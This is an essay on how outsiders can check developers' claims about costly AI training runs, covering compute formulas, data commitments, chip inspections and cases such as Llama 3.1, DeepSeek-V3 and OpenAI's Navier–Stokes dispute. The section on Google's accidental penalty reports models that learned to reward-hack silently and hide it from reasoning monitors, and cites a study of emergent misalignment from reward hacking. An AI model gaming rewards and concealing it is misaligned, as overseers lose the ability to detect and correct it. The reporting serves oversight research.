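# Verifying claims about AI training runs that are too costly to repeat

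## Why outsiders cannot repeat a large training run

Companies that build large AI models make claims about how much computation a model took, which texts it was trained on and which were excluded, what procedure the engineers followed, and what made the model better than its predecessor. Other people act on these claims. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to identify general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and the developer supplies the count. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, states that no technical means of checking such claims currently exists, so enforcement rests on self-reporting.

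The usual way to check a doubtful result is to repeat the work. For the largest models, that can cost a hundred million dollars or more, and cost is not the only obstacle. Anyone who wants to test a developer's claim needs a cheaper method.

### What happens in a training run

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained network and a body of data into a finished model. The network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. A language model's data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

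A large training run consists of about a million steps. In each step, the computer takes a batch of text, often several million tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The loss at a position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one in eight gives a loss of about 2.08, and a probability of one gives zero. The program averages the loss over the batch and works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

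The pretraining loss is the same average taken on text held out of training, and lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. Kaplan adds that labs rarely share such data, although OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss curves in late 2026.

Engineers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights and usually the optimizer's internal state, so that the run can resume after a crash.

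After pretraining a model on raw text, developers train it further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The model learns to behave as an assistant during this later training and gets much of its skill at code and science problems from it. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A developer could therefore report that loss honestly and still leave much of the training undescribed.

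Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.

### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published unusually full figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that the model has 405 billion weights and that pretraining used 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. Pretraining ran on up to 16,384 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of the period. Batches held 4 million tokens at first, 8 million after the first 252 million tokens, and 16 million after 2.87 trillion. At those batch sizes, the run took about 1.15 million steps, close to the 1.2 million in the team's planned schedule.

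Outsiders supplied the price. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that published estimates for runs of this class fall between $60 million and $120 million.

| Quantity | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 405 billion | Llama Team |
| Pretraining text | 15.6 trillion tokens | Llama Team |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Llama Team |
| Chips | up to 16,384 H100s | Llama Team |
| Steps | about 1.15 million | arithmetic from the batch sizes |
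| One saved copy of the weights | about 810 gigabytes | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Cost of the run | $60–120 million | outside estimates |

The run was much messier than the table. Over one stretch of 54 days, the Llama Team counted 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unplanned, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Six came from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without raising an error. The team also changed the data mixture during the run, adding more non-English text, more mathematics and, towards the end, newer web pages, while cutting back on data that had turned out to be low quality. After pretraining, the team did six rounds of further training, each with new human preference data. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the run by following a single recipe fixed on the first day.

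Meta's paper also contains every kind of claim that outsiders might want to test. Besides reporting the compute figure, the team states that it kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the data for the final phase of pretraining, which matters to anyone reading the model's benchmark scores. It also states that the run needed no interventions to correct for divergence, in which loss rises sharply and does not recover. It credits the gains over earlier Llama models mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale. Meta released the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the finished model, but running it doesn't settle any of these four claims.

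### What a repeat would take

Take money first. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. The Llama Team reports about 41 per cent on the full cluster, which implies about 26 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, the run would cost roughly $40 million to $80 million, excluding restarts, failed hours and salaries. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 gave a higher estimate of $170 million for Meta's flagship, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI costs drop 280-fold but harmful incidents rise 56 percent in last year*. Part of the difference probably comes from how each estimator prices a chip-hour.

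The most expensive runs have since far exceeded the 2024 Llama run. Dror Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026, which put the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier measured cost growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016, in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*. At that pace, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. These are outside estimates with wide error bars. Not every leading model needs a run that large. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training stages. That ceiling is less than three times the compute of the Llama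 run, so the 2024 example is still a fair guide to the size of the problem.

These prices cover only the final run and assume that the outsider already has the training method. Developing the method costs far more. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. An outsider who had to rediscover the method would also have to pay part of that research cost, though probably not all of it, since they could learn from what leading developers publish.

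Even an outsider with enough money may not be able to get enough chips. At the speed the Llama Team reports, 16,384 H100s need about 67 days without interruption to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A university group with a hundred of the same chips would need thirty years. The chips also need a network fast enough to exchange results at every step, and storage that can handle checkpoints from all of them at once. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. The organisations with enough hardware for a repeat are mostly the developer's competitors, which have little reason to use a cluster for two months to confirm a rival's numbers, and customers and regulators might not trust their verdict.

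A government that paid for the run and found the chips would still lack the data and the code. Even Meta's long paper describes the text only by its filters and proportions: about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual. Someone could collect 15.6 trillion tokens in those proportions and still have a quite different dataset. If the resulting model scored worse, the developer could blame the data, and nobody could show that the data wasn't the cause.

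Most developers publish less than Meta did in 2024, and Meta itself has since published less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025, which accounts for some of the fall, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and issued no technical report for its next flagship, Llama 4. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training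 data. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The transparency index gives credit for disclosure, and a disclosed figure can still be wrong.

Repeating a run also takes expertise, which is harder to price. Epoch AI puts research staff at 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing the key models it studied. Much of the work at this scale is keeping the run going, and a paper can convey little of the know-how this requires. Meta's engineers, for example, rewrote the software that passes numbers between chips, traced numerical errors by comparing the loss across different ways of splitting up the model, and built tools to find single slow chips that were holding back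 thousands of others.

Even a team with the money, chips, data, code and people to repeat the run would not get exactly the same model. Computers round their numbers, and the total of many rounded numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. On ordinary AI chips that order varies with timing, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain, so two runs that follow the same procedure from the same starting point diverge. The repeat would produce a similar model with different weights, and the developer and the outside team would have to agree on how similar the two models must be to count as a match.

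### Why a proof is easier to check than a model

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, and some of the searches behind those proofs have been enormously expensive, but checking the result takes little work. In a formal proof language such as Lean, a small program called a proof checker confirms that every line follows from earlier lines by a fixed set of rules. The work of checking depends on the proof, not on how long the search took, and a reader can accept the result without trusting whoever produced it. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above one whose product is 8,051 takes some hunting, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

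A finished model contains no proof of how it was trained. The file for Llama 3.1 405B holds 405 billion numbers, and no method exists for confirming from them that the model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or that a particular benchmark was absent from the training data. Many different training runs could have produced a model that behaves in much the same way. Tests of the finished model measure what it can do, but not what happened during training. Evidence for claims about training therefore has to come from records the developer made during the run.

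Liu and Sharma (2026) conclude in *Training Witnesses* that asking readers to reproduce expensive runs is impractical, and that the burden of proof belongs with the trainer, who should produce evidence during the run that others can check at low cost. That seems right, but a developer could write the records afterwards to fit the claim.

### Fixing a record without revealing it

Hashing is an old cryptographic tool that helps guard against records written after the fact, and it takes little computation. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a standard method, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A file of many terabytes also gets 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

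Suppose a developer intends to keep a list of 5,000 websites out of its training data. Before the run, it publishes a hash of the list but keeps the list private. A year later, it shows the list to a checker, the party testing the claim, who hashes it and compares the result with the published hash. If the developer has added or dropped a single site since, the two hashes will differ. A hash published in advance like this is a commitment, which fixes a file's content without revealing it. When the content is easy to guess, anyone can hash the likely guesses and look for a match, so the developer adds a long random string to the file before hashing it.

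Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that, before training starts, developers use one combined hash to commit to the description of the network and its training procedure, the dataset, and the initial weights. A commitment proves only that a file existed by a certain date and has not changed. A developer could still commit to one dataset and train on another, and showing that the committed file was the one used in training is much harder.

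### The precedent in medicine

Medical researchers have faced much the same problem with large clinical trials. These trials follow thousands of patients for years, the sponsor is often the company that sells the drug, and few funders will pay for the same trial twice. There is also an ethical obstacle that training runs don't have. Once a trial has shown that a drug saves lives, doctors cannot justify giving half of a new group of patients a placebo just to confirm the result. Medical researchers therefore developed three substitutes for repetition. Sponsors register a trial publicly before it starts, including the outcome they intend to measure. Outside researchers can often obtain individual patient data, which are the records of each participant rather than the published averages. They can then use those records for an independent reanalysis, meaning an analysis by people who did not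 collect the data. Doctors cannot repeat a month of a patient's treatment, but engineers can return to a saved checkpoint and compute the next training step again, so a training run is easier to check in that respect.

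## Stating the claim so that it can fail a check

Researchers who register a clinical trial have to name the outcome they will measure, because no result could contradict a claim as loose as "the drug helps patients". Claims about training runs need to be just as specific. Almost any dataset would fit the description "high-quality, carefully filtered text". Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* includes a sample answer that Stanford's transparency index offers companies, and it is much easier to test: "We acquire publicly available data from only two sources: The Pile and CommonCrawl." Finding one document from a third public source in the training data would refute this.

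Loose wording can also leave people arguing over what a rule means instead of checking facts. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group read OpenAI's own safety framework as requiring extra safeguards for the model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed the model lacked. OpenAI also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. A clarification published together with the result it excuses carries little weight, even if the developer acted in good faith.

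### Seven kinds of claim

Developers' statements often combine several claims that need different evidence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats checking training data, computing work and the training process as separate unsolved problems. The table divides the claims more finely. Its examples of quantity, data and procedure come from Meta's paper on Llama 3.1, and the other three are invented.

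| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Pretraining used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Chip records that give a total outside the stated margin |
| Data included | 17 per cent of the tokens were code | A count over the dataset, or over a random sample, that gives a different share |
| Data excluded | The final phase of pretraining used no training sets from common benchmarks | One passage from those sets in a batch from that phase |
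| Procedure | Nobody intervened to correct a divergence | A log entry, or an unexplained jump between checkpoints, that reveals an intervention |
| Lineage | Training started from random weights | A starting checkpoint that matches another model |
| Cause | The new data mixture raised the test score by five points | Runs with the old mixture, and everything else unchanged, that score about as well |
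| Absence | The developer made no other run above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 | Traces of one such run on any of its chips |

A claim about a quantity needs to state what the quantity covers as well as its unit. A compute figure might cover pretraining alone or also include later training stages, restarts and hours lost to failures, and a checker who compares it with other published figures needs to know which. Terms that describe a model's lineage need definitions too. A developer could start from random weights, train the model on answers from another company's model, and truthfully say that it trained "from scratch". Anyone worried about copying would want the claim to name every model that supplied starting weights or training text. Traces in the finished model can sometimes reveal a source model that the developer left out.

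### Why exclusion and absence are harder to show

A developer can show that a particular encyclopedia article was in the training data by producing the one batch that contained it. To show that the article was absent, the developer has to account for every batch, all 15.6 trillion tokens in Llama's case, and convince the checker that the run used no others. A checker can refute a claim of absence by finding a single passage from the article in the data, but has to search all of the data to refute a claim that the article was included.

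The result of even a complete search depends on what counts as a match. A benchmark question can enter the data as an exact copy, a translation, a paraphrase or a forum thread about the answer, and a search for identical text finds only the exact copy. The developer should define a match in advance, for instance as any thirteen consecutive words in common, and state that the claim doesn't cover paraphrases.

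It is even harder to verify that a run did not happen, because an undeclared run has no log to search. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check that nobody has made a forbidden run, partly by proving which runs did take place. Each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to match each saved copy to the records of a declared run. Governments would also track chip sales so that owners couldn't hide chips from inspectors.

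Large runs are hard to hide from random chip inspections. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 16,384 of them, the size of Meta's cluster, for one run. If every inspected chip reveals its past use, the chance that an inspection of 30 randomly chosen chips misses the run is about (1 − 0.164)³⁰, or 0.5 per cent. But this calculation covers only chips on the inspectors' list. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in buyers' hands, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to locate them all. Someone could still hide a run small enough to fit on the untracked chips. A testable claim that no run took place therefore has to specify a set of chips, a period and a minimum run size.

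### Why a faithful log does not settle the cause

Suppose a checker has confirmed every step of a run. The developer says that a new training method made the model better. That claim concerns a difference:

effect of the method = score with the method − score without it, all else equal

The training log supports only the score with the method, and the developer may never have trained a model without it. Meta, for example, changed both the data and the scale for Llama 3, so even a perfect record of the run couldn't show how much each change contributed. Measuring that requires a comparison run in which only one thing changes, which developers usually do at a smaller scale. It also requires some estimate of random variation, because two runs with different random starting weights will score slightly differently even if the method has no effect.

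People who know the full training procedure can still be wrong about what caused a model's properties. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes a test by a team with access to unreleased versions of Google's Gemini models. The team trained versions that had only been pretrained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. Most of the safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT. The team had expected otherwise, and it warns against extending the result to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

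That warning is sensible because a cause can operate in one setting and not in another. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to cheat their grading during training went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, outside researchers repeated the experiments on openly available models. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared strongly in some tests and not in others. Anyone making a causal claim should therefore state which models and tests it covers.

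### Error, selection and fraud

How much evidence a checker needs also depends on what they suspect. If they suspect an honest mistake, they can assume that the developer's files are genuine and that the developer will probably share them. They need the original settings, code and logs, because a written summary may repeat the mistake. For example, a second engineer who recalculates the compute total from those files might notice that the developer's figure leaves out a later training stage.

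Confirming that a developer's files are genuine does not rule out selective reporting, in which every published figure is true but the developer has left out results that would change the conclusion. Suppose a new method has no effect, and the developer compares it with the old one ten times, using a test that gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A checker who sees only the successful comparison will find nothing wrong with it. To detect the problem, the checker needs a complete list of the runs and a record, made before the results came in, of which comparison was supposed to count.

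If a developer commits fraud, the files themselves may be fake. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a developer that may gain by breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The evidence has to come from something the developer could not alter afterwards, such as a hash published before the run, or from something it does not control, such as chip sales records or the checker's random choice of what to inspect. The checks only have to make exposure likely enough to deter a covert adversary. They offer less protection against a developer that doesn't mind exposure.

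Each level costs more to check than the last, so the parties should agree in advance which one they are paying for. If reviewers accepted the developer's files without verifying that they were genuine, their review may still be good at finding mistakes, but nobody should cite it as proof of the files' authenticity.

### OpenAI and Buckmaster's prompts

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar prize. They proved that a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in finite time under a smooth outside force. Because the proof passed the proof checker Lean, the argument that followed was about whether the model had learned from someone else's unpublished work, not about the mathematics.

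Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem. In August they had proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he became suspicious because OpenAI had started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that he believes were about the pair, and because its proof used an outside force, an approach he says almost nobody else was pursuing. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the Codex sessions and says he got no answer. He has not accused anyone of using the data, but he has called for an independent investigation.

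The worry is plausible because, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on content from individual Codex accounts unless the user opts out. Separate agreements cover business accounts, and Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its public release. Its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved its own Euler problem, a version without an outside force, by totally different methods. Scientific American, which reported the briefing, added that the full Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Quanta Magazine noted, which could explain the similarity without a leak. The official problem also includes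 versions with an outside force, and OpenAI gave every version to some group of agents. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the prompts leaked.

OpenAI's denial changed within two days. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) said the company could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. On the evening of 9 September, the company told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, "including training". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes both statements.

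Both statements could be true, because the later one is much narrower than it sounds. It covers only one person, one product and two months, so it leaves out drafts from before early July, anything Alpöge typed, and any use the pair made of ChatGPT. A cut-off date for user data in training could make the statement true, but OpenAI mentions none in its announcement.

It is also unclear which model the denial covers. OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August and switched its agents to a further-trained version during the effort. If that training began from an older model's weights, or used text that an older model had written, the drafts could have had an effect through the older model. A version precise enough to test would read:

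> The training data and prompts of every model version that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem contained no text that Buckmaster or Alpöge entered into any OpenAI product between the start of their project and 5 September 2026, and no summary, rewrite or model output based on that text. The same is true of the training data of any earlier model that supplied those versions with weights or training text.

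One matching passage would refute the exclusion claim. Buckmaster still has the drafts, so he could give a checker distinctive passages to search for under a confidentiality agreement. If a search of the complete training data found nothing, that would rule out exact copies but not paraphrases. A match would not show that the drafts helped the agents find the proof. Testing that causal claim would require a comparison model trained without the drafts. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts. These could show whether anyone gave the agents the drafts directly, but not what was in the training data, so the exclusion claim remains unverified.

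### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text for signs of misbehaviour. Google avoids penalising what a model writes there, because the model might learn to stop mentioning bad behaviour without giving it up. In October 2026, however, Google disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that in one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task.

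Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of hacks that the model made silently rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

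These figures measure different things. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, hacks that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Reporting only the 61 per cent drop in vocabulary could make the penalty look like a success.

Before Google found the mistake, an engineer who was asked whether the run penalised written reasoning would presumably have said no, and meant it. Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents ("CoT", for chain of thought, is the written reasoning). In the case of the model Claude Opus 4, Redwood suggests that the company had been unclear about whether avoiding this was a priority. A signed statement from a sincere engineer is therefore poor evidence about procedure.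 The claim should concern what the software did:

> At no step of this run did the program that calculated rewards and penalties receive any of the model's written reasoning.

A single logged input that contained the reasoning would refute this, and a checker could look for one without asking what anybody had intended.

Google also makes a causal claim, that the penalty led the model to talk less about hacking. Its evidence is a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, and there the amount of such talk stayed roughly constant. That is the right sort of comparison, though it is only one, and "comparable" leaves room for other differences between the runs. A stricter version of the claim, extended to silent hacking, would be:

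> Across pairs of runs that start from the same checkpoint and differ only in whether the penalty has access to the reasoning, the final share of silent hacks will average at least ten percentage points higher in the runs with access.

The ten-point margin is only an example. Before seeing the results, Google would have to choose its own margin, the number of pairs, and a rule for recognising a silent hack.

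## Checking published figures against each other

A reader can sometimes find an error in a medical paper using only the numbers printed in it. If 20 patients each rate their pain with a whole number, the average can be 3.45 or 3.50 but never 3.47, because no whole number divided by 20 gives 3.47. Readers can check claims about training compute in a similar way, by calculating the total twice from different published numbers and seeing whether the results agree. This takes a few minutes and needs no access to the developer's records.

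### Two ways to count the operations

The parameter-based method starts from the model and its data ("parameters" is another word for weights):

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. Active weights are those the model uses on a given token, which can be all of its weights or only a small part, depending on the model.

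The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute ≈ chips × hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Developers often publish the first two terms multiplied together, as chip-hours.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the methods and recommends the hardware-based one for regulation, mainly because developers guard their chip records less closely than their model designs and datasets. The hardware-based method also works for any training technique. However, it gives one total for everything the chips did, so a regulator who wanted to leave out one technique could not subtract that technique's share.

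### The Llama run, counted both ways

For Llama 3.1 405B, the parameter-based method gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵. The match does little to confirm Meta's figure, because Meta probably used the same formula. The formula also leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones and needs more computation as the text gets longer. A fuller count by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7 per cent higher.

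The hardware-based method is a better test because it uses different numbers. Meta's model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. The chip's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, a figure from Nvidia that *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, uses for its own runs. With Meta's reported utilization of 41 per cent, the result is:

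30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 19 per cent above the parameter-based figure. The card gives a single total for training, so the hours may include later stages that the 3.8 × 10²⁵ figure leaves out. Chip-hours also accumulate while a run restarts. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures reduced the Llama run's utilization by only about 1 per cent, but restarts can reduce it much more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which restarts lowered average utilization from 21 to 18 per cent.

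Utilization is the least certain number in the calculation. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models. If Meta had published its chip-hours without a utilization figure, an outsider could have defended any total from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Engineers also define utilization in two ways. To save memory, a chip may discard intermediate results and compute them again later, and only one of the definitions counts this repeated work. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling the performance of AI hardware, describes a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU chips that achieved 57.8 per cent utilization with the repeated work counted and 46.2 per cent without it. Mixing up the two would change the compute estimate by a quarter. The number format matters even more. Chips typically work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a checker who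 uses the wrong peak speed will be off by a factor of about two.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million run

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported a training cost so low that many people doubted it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the following breakdown for a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
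| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The model has 671 billion weights, but its mixture-of-experts design sends each token through a few small parts of the network, so only 37 billion are active on any token. The parameter-based method gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who used all 671 billion weights by mistake would get a figure eighteen times too high and might accuse DeepSeek of lying.

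With the published hours, a checker can turn the hardware formula around and solve for utilization:

implied utilization = parameter-based compute ÷ (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second)

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed on this kind of arithmetic. DeepSeek's pretraining hours imply a utilization of 35 per cent against the 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent against the 8-bit peak, which is relevant because DeepSeek did part of the work in 8-bit numbers. Neither figure is unusual. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, also close to what DeepSeek reported.

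The same calculation works for other models with published figures. The Apertus figures in the table come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, and all the calculations use the 16-bit peak.

| Model | Active weights | Tokens | Chip-hours | Parameter-based compute | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% |
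| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10²³ | 14% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (pretraining) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.66 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% |

DeepSeek's figure looks ordinary beside the others. Meta's smallest model is the outlier, at 14 per cent. A checker could reasonably ask whether the reported hours cover more than the training run itself, though nobody would suspect Meta of exaggerating them for its cheapest model.

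The $5.576 million is therefore plausible for the final run, but it is only chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. It leaves out earlier experiments, abandoned runs, salaries, data, and the training of any other model whose output DeepSeek used. At OpenAI, final runs took only about a tenth of research compute in 2024. The same ratio would put DeepSeek's research compute at more than $50 million, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows its actual ratio. The estimate for the final run also depends on the rental price. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* assumed cheaper computing and estimated $2.9 million for a run of nearly the same size.

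The check works less well when much of the training is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has about 5 billion active weights, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for it but no token count. At 40 per cent utilization, the two formulas together imply about 100 trillion training tokens, which would be a very large dataset. More likely, many of the hours went into generating attempts at tasks for the model to learn from. Generating text takes about two operations per weight instead of six, and often runs at low utilization. Readers can't tell from the published figures how the hours were divided.

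### How large a mismatch has to be

Erben and colleagues want European regulators to obtain both estimates from the developer and compare them. They write that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, but that a more than tenfold difference would be evidence of non-compliance. In doubtful cases, regulators could ask for the inputs to each formula.

A tenfold limit on the gap between the two estimates is generous. Estimates of 9 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁵ differ by a factor of less than six but fall on opposite sides of the European threshold. When developers publish good figures, the methods agree much more closely than that, as they do for Llama. A regulator should probably start asking questions when the estimates differ by a factor of three.

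Two honest figures can also differ because they use different definitions. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the compute used to write synthetic training data, partly because developers can reuse the data for other models. They acknowledge that a recital in the AI Act supports including it. A developer that follows their advice could report much less compute than one that follows the recital for the same work.

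Comparing a developer's own figures has a more basic weakness, which Erben and colleagues admit, in that it does not detect fraud. Suppose a developer had carried out the Llama run but reported only 3 trillion tokens and 5.9 million chip-hours. The parameter-based method would give 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hardware-based method 8.6 × 10²⁴, both below the European threshold. The implied utilization would still be 35 per cent, because the developer reduced the tokens and the hours by the same proportion. Nobody could find the true token count from the released weights, so a checker would need a figure from someone other than the developer to detect the fraud.

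### Electricity and cloud records

A checker who knows how much electricity a run used can estimate its chip-hours, because a chip that draws 700 watts for an hour uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours. The same arithmetic converts chip-hours to energy, and it shows that the H100s in the Llama run would have used about 21.6 gigawatt-hours at their rated power.

Published energy and emissions figures are of limited use for checking reported chip-hours, because developers often calculate them from those hours. Meta's card reports 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the 405B model, 2,040 for the 70B and 420 for the 8B. Each comes to about 290 tonnes per million chip-hours. Meta evidently multiplied the hours by a constant, so the emissions would match the hours even if the hours were wrong. Hugging Face's *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training* quotes Meta as explaining that,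 for the earlier Llama 2, it used the chips' rated power as an estimate and left out cooling and networking.

A reading from the electricity supplier's meter would be independent. Running 16,384 H100s at rated power takes about 11.5 megawatts, before cooling, and the run would have used them for around 78 days. A large run can also leave a recognisable pattern in power use. The Llama Team describes this in a passage of Meta's paper quoted by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. Tens of thousands of chips can pause together, for instance to save a checkpoint, and instantly change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. A timed record of these swings might help to date a run. But the meter measures the whole building's use. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips and pretraining used at most 16,384 of them, so the supplier could not have told how much of the electricity went to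 Llama.

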